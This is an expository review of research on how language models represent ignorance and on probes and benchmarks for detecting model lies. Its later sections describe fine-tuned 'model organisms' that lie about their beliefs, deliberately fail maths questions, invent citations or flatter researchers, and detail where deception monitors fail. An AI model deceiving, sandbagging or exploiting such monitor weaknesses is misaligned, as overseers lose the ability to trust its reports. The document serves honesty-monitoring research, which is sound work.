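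Lu had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer questions about mathematics and film actors, with eight attempts per question. He then picked one right and one wrong answer to each question and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. He kept a pair only if the probability of "yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each answer. Two of the four resulting groups are conflicts, in which the model either rejects a right answer or endorses a wrong one, such as 197 for 14 × 14. A probe for correctness should score the rejected right answers above the endorsed wrong ones, and a probe for self-judgement should do the reverse.

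Directions trained only on correctness followed the model's judgement. Lu trained them on one subject and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, they tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87. Lu then calculated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement, averaging over the groups to hold the other variable constant. The self-judgement direction transferred in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction scored below chance in every test, from 0.17 to 0.44.

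The correctness direction was designed to hold self-judgement constant, yet it scored below chance on the conflict cases. This may be because Lu reduced self-judgement to yes or no. If a model endorses its right answers more strongly than its wrong ones, some of that difference in strength will remain in the correctness direction. The direction would then favour the wrong answers that the model endorsed in the conflict cases.

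A probe that follows the model's judgement is poor for checking facts, but it suits honesty monitoring, which should not flag confident errors. Lu's result therefore makes correctness probes more useful for monitoring honesty than their labels suggest. However, the result does not extend to ignorance, because the analysis excluded every pair in which the model was undecided about either answer. Lu also notes that the signal may reflect commitment to an answer instead of an assessment of it. In that case, a model that has committed to a guess could appear to believe it.

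Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether these probes use anything private to the model. They trained classifiers to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. On standard tests, the model's own states gave no advantage, but in the comparable memory experiment, people predicted their own performance better than an outside judge did. Ashuach and colleagues suspect that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which would hide any private knowledge. Lu cites their study as evidence that private knowledge can appear in some subject areas when models disagree. Developers should therefore test a knowledge score on questions that one model can answer and another cannot.

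### Information that a probe finds and a model may not use

With labelled examples, a probe can extract a property from a model's hidden states, but this doesn't show that the model uses the property to choose its words. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both extraction and use in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. On a multiple-choice exam, they labeled questions "confident" if the entropy of the model's probabilities over the four options was in the lowest quarter, and "uncertain" if it was in the highest. Features that were more active in uncertain right answers than in confident right ones counted as tracking uncertainty. Features that were more active in confident wrong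 answers than in confident right ones counted as tracking error. In Llama, 700 features tracked only uncertainty, 255 tracked only error, and 102 tracked both.

The researchers next set features to zero while the model ran. Removing a feature that tracked only uncertainty often damaged the model's performance, lowering accuracy by 10 percentage points in the worst case. Removing one that tracked only error had almost no effect, with an average change in accuracy of −0.03 points. Patel and colleagues say that these features reliably track the model's errors, although suppressing them does not affect its output.

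However, the evidence for reliable tracking is thin. The researchers tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these differences may be due to chance. When they divided questions at the median entropy instead of comparing the outer quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's error features stayed in that category, though most of the others became features for both. The error features also predicted mistakes little better than guessing. A simpler interpretation is that these features contain little information about confident errors, so the model has little to use.

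In Llama, suppressing 55 of the features that tracked both conditions cut the average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205, while accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.0%. If the entropy uses natural logarithms and the other options share the remaining probability equally, this is like raising the probability of the preferred option from about 76% to about 96%. Patel and colleagues call these features detrimental to the output. But suppressing them looks harmful for honesty, because the model becomes far more certain and only slightly more accurate. Its wrong answers would then come with less internal sign of doubt, which is closer to confabulation than to bluffing.

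Just three of these features, at a single layer, predicted whether Llama would be right with an AUROC of 0.787. The entropy of its output did about as well, at 0.805, so this information was also available from the output probabilities. Yet Llama made limited use of it when given "I don't know" as a fifth option. It chose that option for 9% of questions, which raised accuracy on the rest to 63.7%. A classifier using the three features could withhold 10% of answers and reach 66.0%. If the extra option left Llama's other answers unchanged, Llama would have got about 56% of the questions it declined wrong, compared with about 73% of those the classifier withheld.

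This gap resembles the one between monitoring and control in human memory, but it isn't proof of bluffing. The classifier learned from about 7,000 questions marked right or wrong, and the model may have no equivalent way to interpret its own features. Calling an answer a bluff requires evidence that the model itself can interpret the signal of ignorance.

Interventions can provide such evidence, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used them only to study truth. They shifted hidden states just before the end of a statement and compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random one. Shifting along their "true" direction had a standardised effect of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for a direction calculated as the simple difference between averages. They did not shift anything along the "neither" direction, so they did not test whether it makes a model more or less likely to say "I don't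 know".

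## Intervention studies: what produces the signal of not knowing

A probe can find a direction in a model's hidden states that correlates with ignorance even if the model never uses that direction. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden states along that direction while the model runs and check whether its answer changes. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) did this with features that distinguish names a model has learned about from names it has not.

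### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from a public database and asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers dropped the names in between. They then used sparse autoencoders to rewrite the hidden state at the end of each name as a list of features, and scored every feature by

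separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

The researchers reversed the sign to find features for unknown names. The best features worked for all four kinds of name, and separation levelled off around the ninth layer of the smaller model, about a third of the way through. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

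To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers changed the hidden states directly, a method called steering:

new state = old state + α · d

where d is the feature's direction and α the strength of the push. Steering towards "unknown" made the smaller chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model decline a question about a famous player. Steering towards "known" made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, though it lowered the overall rate of refusal only slightly. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

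The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, and such a large addition might cause refusals that have little to do with the feature's normal role. In a second, more convincing experiment, Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that no part of the model could write along the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply, so the chat model seems to rely on this direction when it declines.

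The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training, so training a model to decline may connect refusals to a signal of unfamiliarity the model already had. The same signal also affects recall. Some attention heads that fetch facts about a name attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering towards "unknown" weakened this attention even when the model knew the name.

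These features still don't show whether models represent missing knowledge separately from unfamiliar names, because the researchers classified whole names rather than single facts. They would count a famous composer as known if the model got two facts about her right, even if it had never learned her birthplace.

### Declining by default

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a fuller mechanism in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online series on how language models work internally. They traced which features activated or suppressed others while Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a single question.

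One question was about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. Without chat formatting, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same question in a chat, its reply was an apology saying that it could find no record of him. The apology depended on a group of "can't answer" features, which received input from features that respond to any chat prompt. Declining is therefore the default in this circuit, and the model can answer only if something suppresses that default.

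For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers did this. When the researchers activated those features in the Batkin question, the model named a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question, although the equivalent intervention had worked on Gemma. Most effects required activations far above the features' normal levels. The researchers took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

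### A familiar name with a missing fact

This circuit suggests how a model could confidently give the wrong birthplace for a famous composer:

1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features.
2. The composer's name activates known-entity features, because the model has learned plenty about her music.
3. Those features suppress "can't answer", although none of the stored facts is her birthplace.
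4. Features for composers and cities now determine the reply, and the model answers "Vienna".

Anthropic's researchers found a real case of this kind when they asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Several of the known-entity features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the known-answer features were inactive and the model declined without intervention.

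Whether the Karpathy answer is a confabulation or a bluff depends on how much of the "can't answer" signal remained. If recognising his name removed the signal, nothing in this circuit represented the model's lack of knowledge, so the answer was a confabulation. But suppression comes in degrees, so a faint signal may remain while the model answers, and some cases may have no sharp line between confabulation and bluffing.

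The answer also partly resembles a confident error, because the model had some basis for linking Karpathy to the paper. He is known for deep learning, and the paper is among the best known in that field. Recognising his name may explain why the model answered at all, and the association may explain why it named that paper.

Ferrando and colleagues offer some evidence for bluffs, in which a model answers despite an internal signal of not knowing. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they excluded every question the model declined and found a feature that was more active just before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, this feature responds to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. However, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.73, and this part of the study was correlational.

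If a knowledge score were based on known-entity features, its worst errors would be on familiar names. It would indicate that the model knew the answer to the Karpathy question. If the wrong answer also had little internal support, the monitor would flag a guess as a lie.

### Errors with and without an association behind them

Cheang and colleagues used an intervention to separate confident errors from unsupported guesses. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the person's name, so that later tokens could no longer draw on it, and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

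JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½ (P + Q)

where P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking and KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 if blocking changes nothing. They set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as driven by learned associations with the person, and the rest as unassociated.

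Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Associated errors made up 16% of its mistakes and were more common for well-known people, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. In the most popular of three groups, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. In the least popular group, the figures were 1% and 94%.

The researchers then tested how well five signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

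| Signal | Unassociated errors, Llama | Associated errors, Llama | Unassociated errors, Mistral | Associated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

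Detecting Llama's unassociated errors from page visits alone scored 0.87, close to the 0.93 from its hidden states. The probes may largely be detecting how obscure the person is. A more demanding test would use only famous people, for whom about a third of Llama's answers were still unassociated errors.

Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the models to decline. They paired 1,000 questions that had produced one kind of error with refusals, and 1,000 questions the model had answered correctly with its original answers. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but also 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions that had produced associated errors.

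Training had taught Llama to decline some questions it could answer, and it declined questions that had led to associated errors at almost the same rate (the two figures are 28% and 29.5%). It treated these errors much as it treated knowledge, as the definition of a confident error requires.

The sorting builds in part of the result. The researchers selected associated errors because they depended on attention to the name, so they acknowledge that finding this dependence later proves little. As a check, they instead corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, and associated errors again behaved like correct answers. This check is not fully independent, because corrupting a name removes much the same information as blocking attention to it.

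The divergence measure may also tend to classify high-probability errors as associated. Blocking the name changes the probabilities a lot if they were concentrated on one answer, but usually less if they were spread over many. This would help explain why the probability of the answer can't be used to separate associated errors from correct answers. The refusal training provides better evidence, since the researchers didn't use it to sort the errors.

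The split between the two groups is also imprecise. The threshold is the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it, so some "unassociated" errors may still depend on learned associations. The other group could include guesses based only on a person's name. If a model sees a Japanese surname and guesses a common Japanese first name for the father, blocking the surname would change the guess, even though the model knows nothing about the family.

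The study also suggests how ignorance might leave a trace. For unassociated errors, the hidden states at the name had about 5% smaller norms in Llama's middle layers, and they matched the main directions in the feed-forward weights less well. This is roughly the weak output expected from a key-value memory that finds no good match. Less information then reached the last token, whose hidden state stayed closer to what the prompt's wording alone would produce.

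Probes trained on both kinds of error together reached an AUROC of about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 when trained and tested on unassociated errors alone. Developers building a knowledge score should therefore not train it on confident errors labelled as ignorance.

### Where the judgment is made

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied the judgment itself. They asked models whether they could answer a question correctly and computed

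J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

They used causal tracing to locate this judgment. They corrupted the tokens naming the subject of a question, which disturbed the judgment, and then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time. A layer matters if restoring it brings back the original judgment.

In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, restoration worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network. Earlier work had placed factual recall about one-third of the way through. The best layer was still 20 or 21 of 28 when the researchers reworded the judgment prompt in five ways. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on new facts mainly changed the early and middle layers, while training on judgments mainly changed the late ones.

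This suggests that the judgment draws on the results of recall, but the two findings aren't directly comparable because the figure for recall comes from different models that were producing facts, not a "yes" or "no". The late effect also came mostly from the tokens after the question, where the model prepares its reply. Restoring the question's own tokens worked best in the early and middle layers. Any yes-or-no reply might show this pattern. Fu and colleagues accept that the location depends on the prompt, the tokens and the kind of intervention.

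### New facts and old judgments

If recall and judgment are partly separate, training can change one without the other. Fu and colleagues trained seven models on new facts, then measured accuracy on other questions and how well J separated the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after further training on judgments |
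|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, while the judgment got worse in six. Two of those six were close to guessing from the start, so their declines mean little, and several of the other declines were small. In a separate set of runs, the 7-billion-parameter model's judgment fell much further, from 0.735 to 0.592, while the 14-billion-parameter model's again improved slightly. The direction of the effect, though not its size, seems fairly reliable for the smaller models whose judgment was useful to begin with.

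The problem occurs with more than one kind of training. Fu and colleagues used MEMIT, a method for writing chosen facts directly into a model's weights, to edit 200 facts. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, while the AUROC of the judgment fell from 0.594 to 0.553. In another experiment, a gentler form of training left accuracy on other questions almost unchanged at 68%, but the AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.603. The AUROC of the model's answer probability also fell, from 0.730 to 0.571, so reading output probabilities would not avoid the problem.

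Further training on judgments restored the AUROC in these seven models. This suggests that the updated networks still contained usable information about what they could answer, but that the old way of reading it no longer worked. The retrained judge may also have learned which questions are hard in general. In two older Llama models, training on judgments never raised the AUROC above 0.5.

An honesty monitor faces the same risk if developers train its knowledge score once and then keep updating the model. In the closest test, Fu and colleagues trained a judge after the first of three updates and then froze it. The frozen judge's AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.776 and then 0.754, while that of a judge retrained after every update stayed near 0.80.

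The frozen judge's errors changed far more than its AUROC. Of the questions the model got wrong, the judge judged that the model could answer 46% after the first update and 75% after the third. In signal detection terms, sensitivity fell a little, but the scores moved a long way relative to the fixed criterion.

In the invented example of a monitor with two scores, the best rule flagged about 1% of guesses, and 80% of its flags were lies. Suppose the monitor's knowledge score drifted as the frozen judge's did. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, they would rise by about 0.8 standard deviations for unknown items and 0.6 for known ones. The monitor would then flag 3.4% of guesses, and only 65% of its flags would be lies. A developer could correct most of this by resetting the cut-off on freshly labelled questions, but would first have to notice the drift. A check of AUROC alone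 could easily miss it.

The score can also become outdated in the opposite direction. Of the questions Qwen2.5-3B would have answered correctly, it judged that it couldn't answer 86% after learning new facts, up from 68% before. A monitor that relied on this judgment would assume the model didn't know those answers and could miss lies about them.

### Whether confidence drives the decision to answer

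Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide whether to decline to answer. They gave models factual questions with four options, then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining. Every question had a correct option, although in the second round they warned the models that some might not.

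GPT-4o answered 63.7% of questions correctly when it had to answer. With the fifth option available, it declined 56.6% of questions and got 69.1% of the others right. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of which questions it would decline than their difficulty or topic. But it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right, assuming its answers to the others stayed the same.

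To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred one of the four answers over declining and 25 on which the preference was weak, all of which it had answered correctly. They used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as a direction for confidence. They then shifted the hidden state along this direction by at most 6% of its length, far less than Ferrando and colleagues did. The model declined 66.5% of questions when steered furthest toward low confidence, 7.0% when steered furthest toward high confidence, and 28.2% without steering.

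Steering clearly controls whether the model declines, but the steering direction may represent something narrower than confidence. The researchers built it from the gap between the model's best answer and the fifth option, declining to answer, so steering along it may only change how strongly the model favors that option. Steering with a direction built from questions without a fifth option would be a stronger test.

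The same problem affects their analysis of how steering works. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the option to decline toward the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But a shift in probability away from the option to decline is almost the same as declining less often, so this shift is bound to explain much of the effect.

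The distinction is still useful for telling bluffs from confabulations. If training makes a model more confident about things it doesn't know, it weakens the signal of ignorance and produces confabulations. If training only lowers the confidence a model needs before it answers, the signal stays and the model bluffs. Kumaran and colleagues also varied the confidence required to answer, by telling models to decline when their confidence fell below a stated threshold. As the threshold rose, GPT-4o declined more often and the answers it still gave became more accurate. The first wording of the instruction had little effect on Gemma, and the researchers had to rephrase it.

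Gemma's confidence also poorly predicted whether its answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.62. A probe on the hidden states just before the answer reached only 0.59. When steering raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. A signal can therefore control whether a model declines to answer while containing little information about whether it knows the answer, so changing refusals by intervening on a signal doesn't by itself show that the signal would give an accurate knowledge score.

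The models also seem to use more than one kind of confidence. The researchers asked each model to rate its earlier answer in words. These ratings separated right from wrong answers less well than the probabilities did, yet for all four models they improved predictions of when the model would decline. The two measures correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4. A monitor that uses just one would miss part of what leads a model to decline.

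### Cue familiarity in people and in models

The Karpathy case fits the cue-familiarity account of human memory well. A familiar name made the model ready to answer even though it lacked the relevant fact, much as numbers people had practised with led them to expect that they could retrieve a sum they had never learned. Suppressing the known-entity features made the model decline to answer, which is causal evidence that familiarity had this effect in the model, though only from a few prompts.

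Fu and colleagues ran a larger test of the effect of familiar material, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to judge its own knowledge. They placed short texts before 1,460 questions and removed any text that contained the correct answer.

| Text before the question | Average J | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
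| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 43.6% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

Incorrect sentences on the right topic raised the judgment most, although accuracy fell slightly. In Koriat's letter experiment, wrong letters likewise strengthened people's feeling of knowing. Unrelated words lowered the judgment sharply without hurting accuracy, perhaps because the judge's training included no such prompts.

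In another test, the researchers chose 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. The average judgment was 0.41 when the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 when they were nearly always the same. Judgments of correctness should have been low throughout. For an honesty monitor, high scores on the repeated answers may be appropriate, since a stable wrong answer is often a confident error. But a stable answer could also be a default guess that the model gives whenever it knows nothing. Fu and colleagues note that they had no untrained model for comparison, so their training may have created this sensitivity to cues.

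The timing is harder to compare. People can judge whether they know an answer before they have time to retrieve it. The name features in Gemma 2 appear early enough to play a similar role and also affect how strongly the model searches for facts about the name. The judgment in Qwen2.5 peaks later and may depend on what recall has produced, which is closer to Koriat's accessibility account. A model could use both kinds of signal, as people may, but this evidence comes from different models and tasks.

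People who find nothing relevant in memory usually say so without special training, but models learn to decline unfamiliar questions through training. Claude's underlying model answered one such question with "Pickleball", and the habit of declining came from later training. Developers can therefore strengthen or weaken this habit, and a model that stops declining may still have the features for unknown names.

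## Lie-detector tests: how belief is established and what is left out

Published accuracy figures for honesty monitors come from test sets of lies and honest statements. To build such a set, researchers need false statements that the model believes are false, but they cannot look up what a model believes.

### Keeping only what the model knows

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the right one. This excludes honest mistakes and popular errors that a model may have copied from its training text. Researchers usually apply the definition by asking each question under a neutral prompt, keeping the questions the model answers correctly, and asking those again under a prompt that instructs it to lie or gives it a reason to. If the model correctly answered "Graz" under the neutral prompt and answers "Vienna" under the second, the second answer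 counts as a lie.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter check. Each of its 1,500 examples gives the model a reason to misstate a fact. The benchmark also asks about the same fact three times without pressure, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the model has no answer or its answers conflict, the benchmark records "no belief" and never counts what the model said under pressure as a lie. The belief can be false, so a model can lie by contradicting its own confident error.

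Asking three times should catch most guesses that vary, but a stable confabulation would still pass as a firm belief.

How MASK treats missing beliefs also affects its honesty score, which is 1 minus the share of all examples on which the model lies. Suppose two models each lie on 40% of the questions on which they have a belief. A model with beliefs on 60% of the questions scores 76%, while one with beliefs on 90% scores 64%, and looks less honest only because it has beliefs on more questions. Ren and colleagues found that larger models give consistent answers more often, and that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60). Some of that decline may reflect a larger number of beliefs rather than a greater tendency to lie. Leaving out the "no belief" examples, as they do in some of their analyses, gives a fairer comparison.

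Other researchers keep uncertain statements and count them as honest. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does not label a reply deceptive if confusion or an unsupported inference can explain it, unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead. Confident wording alone does not count as such evidence. These rules group confabulations, and probably most bluffs, with correct answers.

### When every falsehood in the test is a lie

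Filtering by known answers removes confabulations, bluffs and most confident errors before any detector is applied, because the model also gets those questions wrong under the neutral prompt. Of the unhedged answers about the composer's birthplace, only the honest "Graz" and the lie "Vienna" remain.

The test is easier than it looks because the model knows every answer, so every false answer in the set is a lie and nearly every true one is honest. A program that ignored the model and checked each answer in an encyclopedia would get an almost perfect score. A probe that detects weak internal support for an answer might do as well, although in ordinary use it would also flag guesses. A high score therefore can't show that a detector responds to lying rather than to error or weak support.

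### Apollo's probe and its threshold

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a widely used deception probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train it. The researcher supplies the same reply, such as "The blue whale is the…", under two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The probe learns to use the model's hidden states during the reply to identify which prompt the model was given. It ignores the reply's last five tokens, so the text it learns from stops before the statement becomes true or false.

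The training procedure should make the probe respond to intent. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 versions of the probe on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of the two prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. A probe that detects intent should not flag sincere guesses, but the training statements are simple facts about the world, so they provide few examples of sincere guesses for the probe to learn from.

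Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe averaging the probe's scores over each reply, then setting the threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies exceed it. Their released code instead pooled the scores of single tokens from all replies and used the 99th percentile as the threshold. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the probe's hit rate on a role-playing dataset fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must be higher, since it catches fewer lies, so the original one was flagging more than 1% of ordinary replies.

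Small changes to the threshold can matter even more for models that act over many steps. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs containing a falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Because the false-alarm rates are per turn, an honest run of 20 turns would still have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm at the 1% threshold, if false alarms were independent.

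### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on more varied lies. It covers six scenarios, which differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. In one, the model has to convince the user of something false about itself, for example that it is human. In another, researchers fine-tuned a model to treat the user as having a particular gender but to deny knowing it. A third uses multiple-choice questions about biological and computer security. The user says that a correct answer will help to build a weapon, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answered correctly under harmless wordings. (A further scenario concerns models that deny knowing something hazardous.)

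Kretschmar and colleagues found that Apollo's probe and the older method of asking unrelated questions performed close to chance in many of these settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* retested several kinds of probe on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table gives AUROCs for a standard linear probe at two depths, and for a probe trained and tested on separate halves of the same dataset.

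| Scenario | Standard probe, early layer | Standard probe, later layer | Probe trained on the same scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Secret about the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Dangerous multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |

In the first two scenarios, the hidden states contain a signal that separates the lies perfectly, but a probe trained elsewhere doesn't reliably detect it. The perfect separation may also reflect something other than lying, such as the topic of the question. On the multiple-choice questions, by contrast, even a probe trained on them separates the two groups imperfectly.

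Faulty labels may be part of the reason. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual refusal training to check the source of these questions, and it disagreed with about 30% of the official answers. For Llama 3.3 70B's replies in Liars' Bench, the checking model disagreed with the official answer for 13% of those labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies.

Lucky guesses that pass the filter could produce this kind of imbalance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses the other 400. A single neutral check keeps the 600 and about 100 lucky guesses. Under pressure, the model lies on 20% of the questions it knows, which gives 120 lies. If it guesses again on the other 100, it gets about 75 wrong, and the test counts these as lies too. Guesses are then 14% of the questions but 38% of the recorded lies. Requiring a correct answer to three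 different wordings would cut guesses to 4% of the recorded lies if the guesses were independent. Liars' Bench uses several wordings, but guesses at rewordings of one question are unlikely to be independent.

### Prompted liars and trained liars

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published the broadest comparison of lie detectors so far. They wanted to know whether detection improves as models become more capable, and whether it still works on models that learned to lie during training.

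To test prompted lying, the researchers started with trivia questions, removed those with wrong or ambiguous official answers, and, for each model, kept only the ones it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked each question twice, once under one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty and once under one of 64 encouraging lies. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged. The test had about 5,000 replies, and they ran it on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

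They compared four detectors:

- Apollo's probe, which reads the hidden states during the reply.
- A new probe called Did-You-Lie, which reads the hidden state at the model's yes-or-no answer when someone asks whether it has just lied.
- A classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the reply and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reply and written reasoning, but not the prompt that told it to lie.

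All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. On the largest models, the probes often reached a balanced accuracy of around 0.9. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it does not flag, so a detector that never flags anything scores 0.5.

To study trained lying, the researchers created seven kinds of model organism on each of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, then dropped one organism that did not lie consistently, leaving 13. One kind steers people away from harming animals, one overpraises work by apparent Anthropic researchers, one invents citations about AI safety, and one promotes itself. Another holds that the user is female and another that the user is male, and both deny knowing the user's gender. The last kind deliberately fails maths questions asked in English. All of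 them reason openly about the behaviour before answering but deny it in the answer.

To check the organisms' beliefs, the researchers discarded every reply whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also gave some organisms new tasks that depended on it. One task was to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective reveals the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the intended belief in 60% of such cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about failing on purpose for 94% of new maths questions.

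| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These figures are medians, and those for prompted lies come from the Qwen models used to build the organisms. Cooney and colleagues conclude that Did-You-Lie retains the most signal on trained lies, but its AUROC is the same as that of Apollo's probe. Most of the difference in balanced accuracy seems to come from where the thresholds are set. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.68. Did-You-Lie nearly reaches that limit, while Apollo's probe falls well below it. Apollo's probe would do better with a different threshold, but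 would still be far too unreliable to support a confident claim about what a model believes.

Did-You-Lie is arguably the most robust of the three methods. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the instructions behind the gender organisms, without fine-tuning it, Did-You-Lie reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the other two stayed close to 0.5. So fine-tuning seems to have weakened Did-You-Lie, whereas the others couldn't detect this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since had more success with models trained to lie.

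The judge did best on the trained organisms, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed its belief. Verifying what a model secretly believes is itself a form of lie detection, so a test with verified beliefs contains only lies that some method can already expose.

On prompted lies, the judge scored 0.52 to 0.60 for four older models that don't write out their reasoning, compared with 0.74 to 0.99 for the rest. It presumably identified many of those four models' trivia answers as wrong. If so, it didn't treat a wrong answer as proof of a lie, which is the correct policy even though it lowers the judge's score on this test.

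### Trained liars that may not be lying

A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may still believe it is blue, may have come to believe it is green, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of earlier open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed what they were supposed to be denying.

For three of the families, the developers had checked only that the organisms behaved as intended. One family's developers wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose). The best-supported family was an earlier set of organisms with a secret about the user's gender, but in Cooney and colleagues' own tests, even the version trained to treat users as female assumed a male user 23% of the time.

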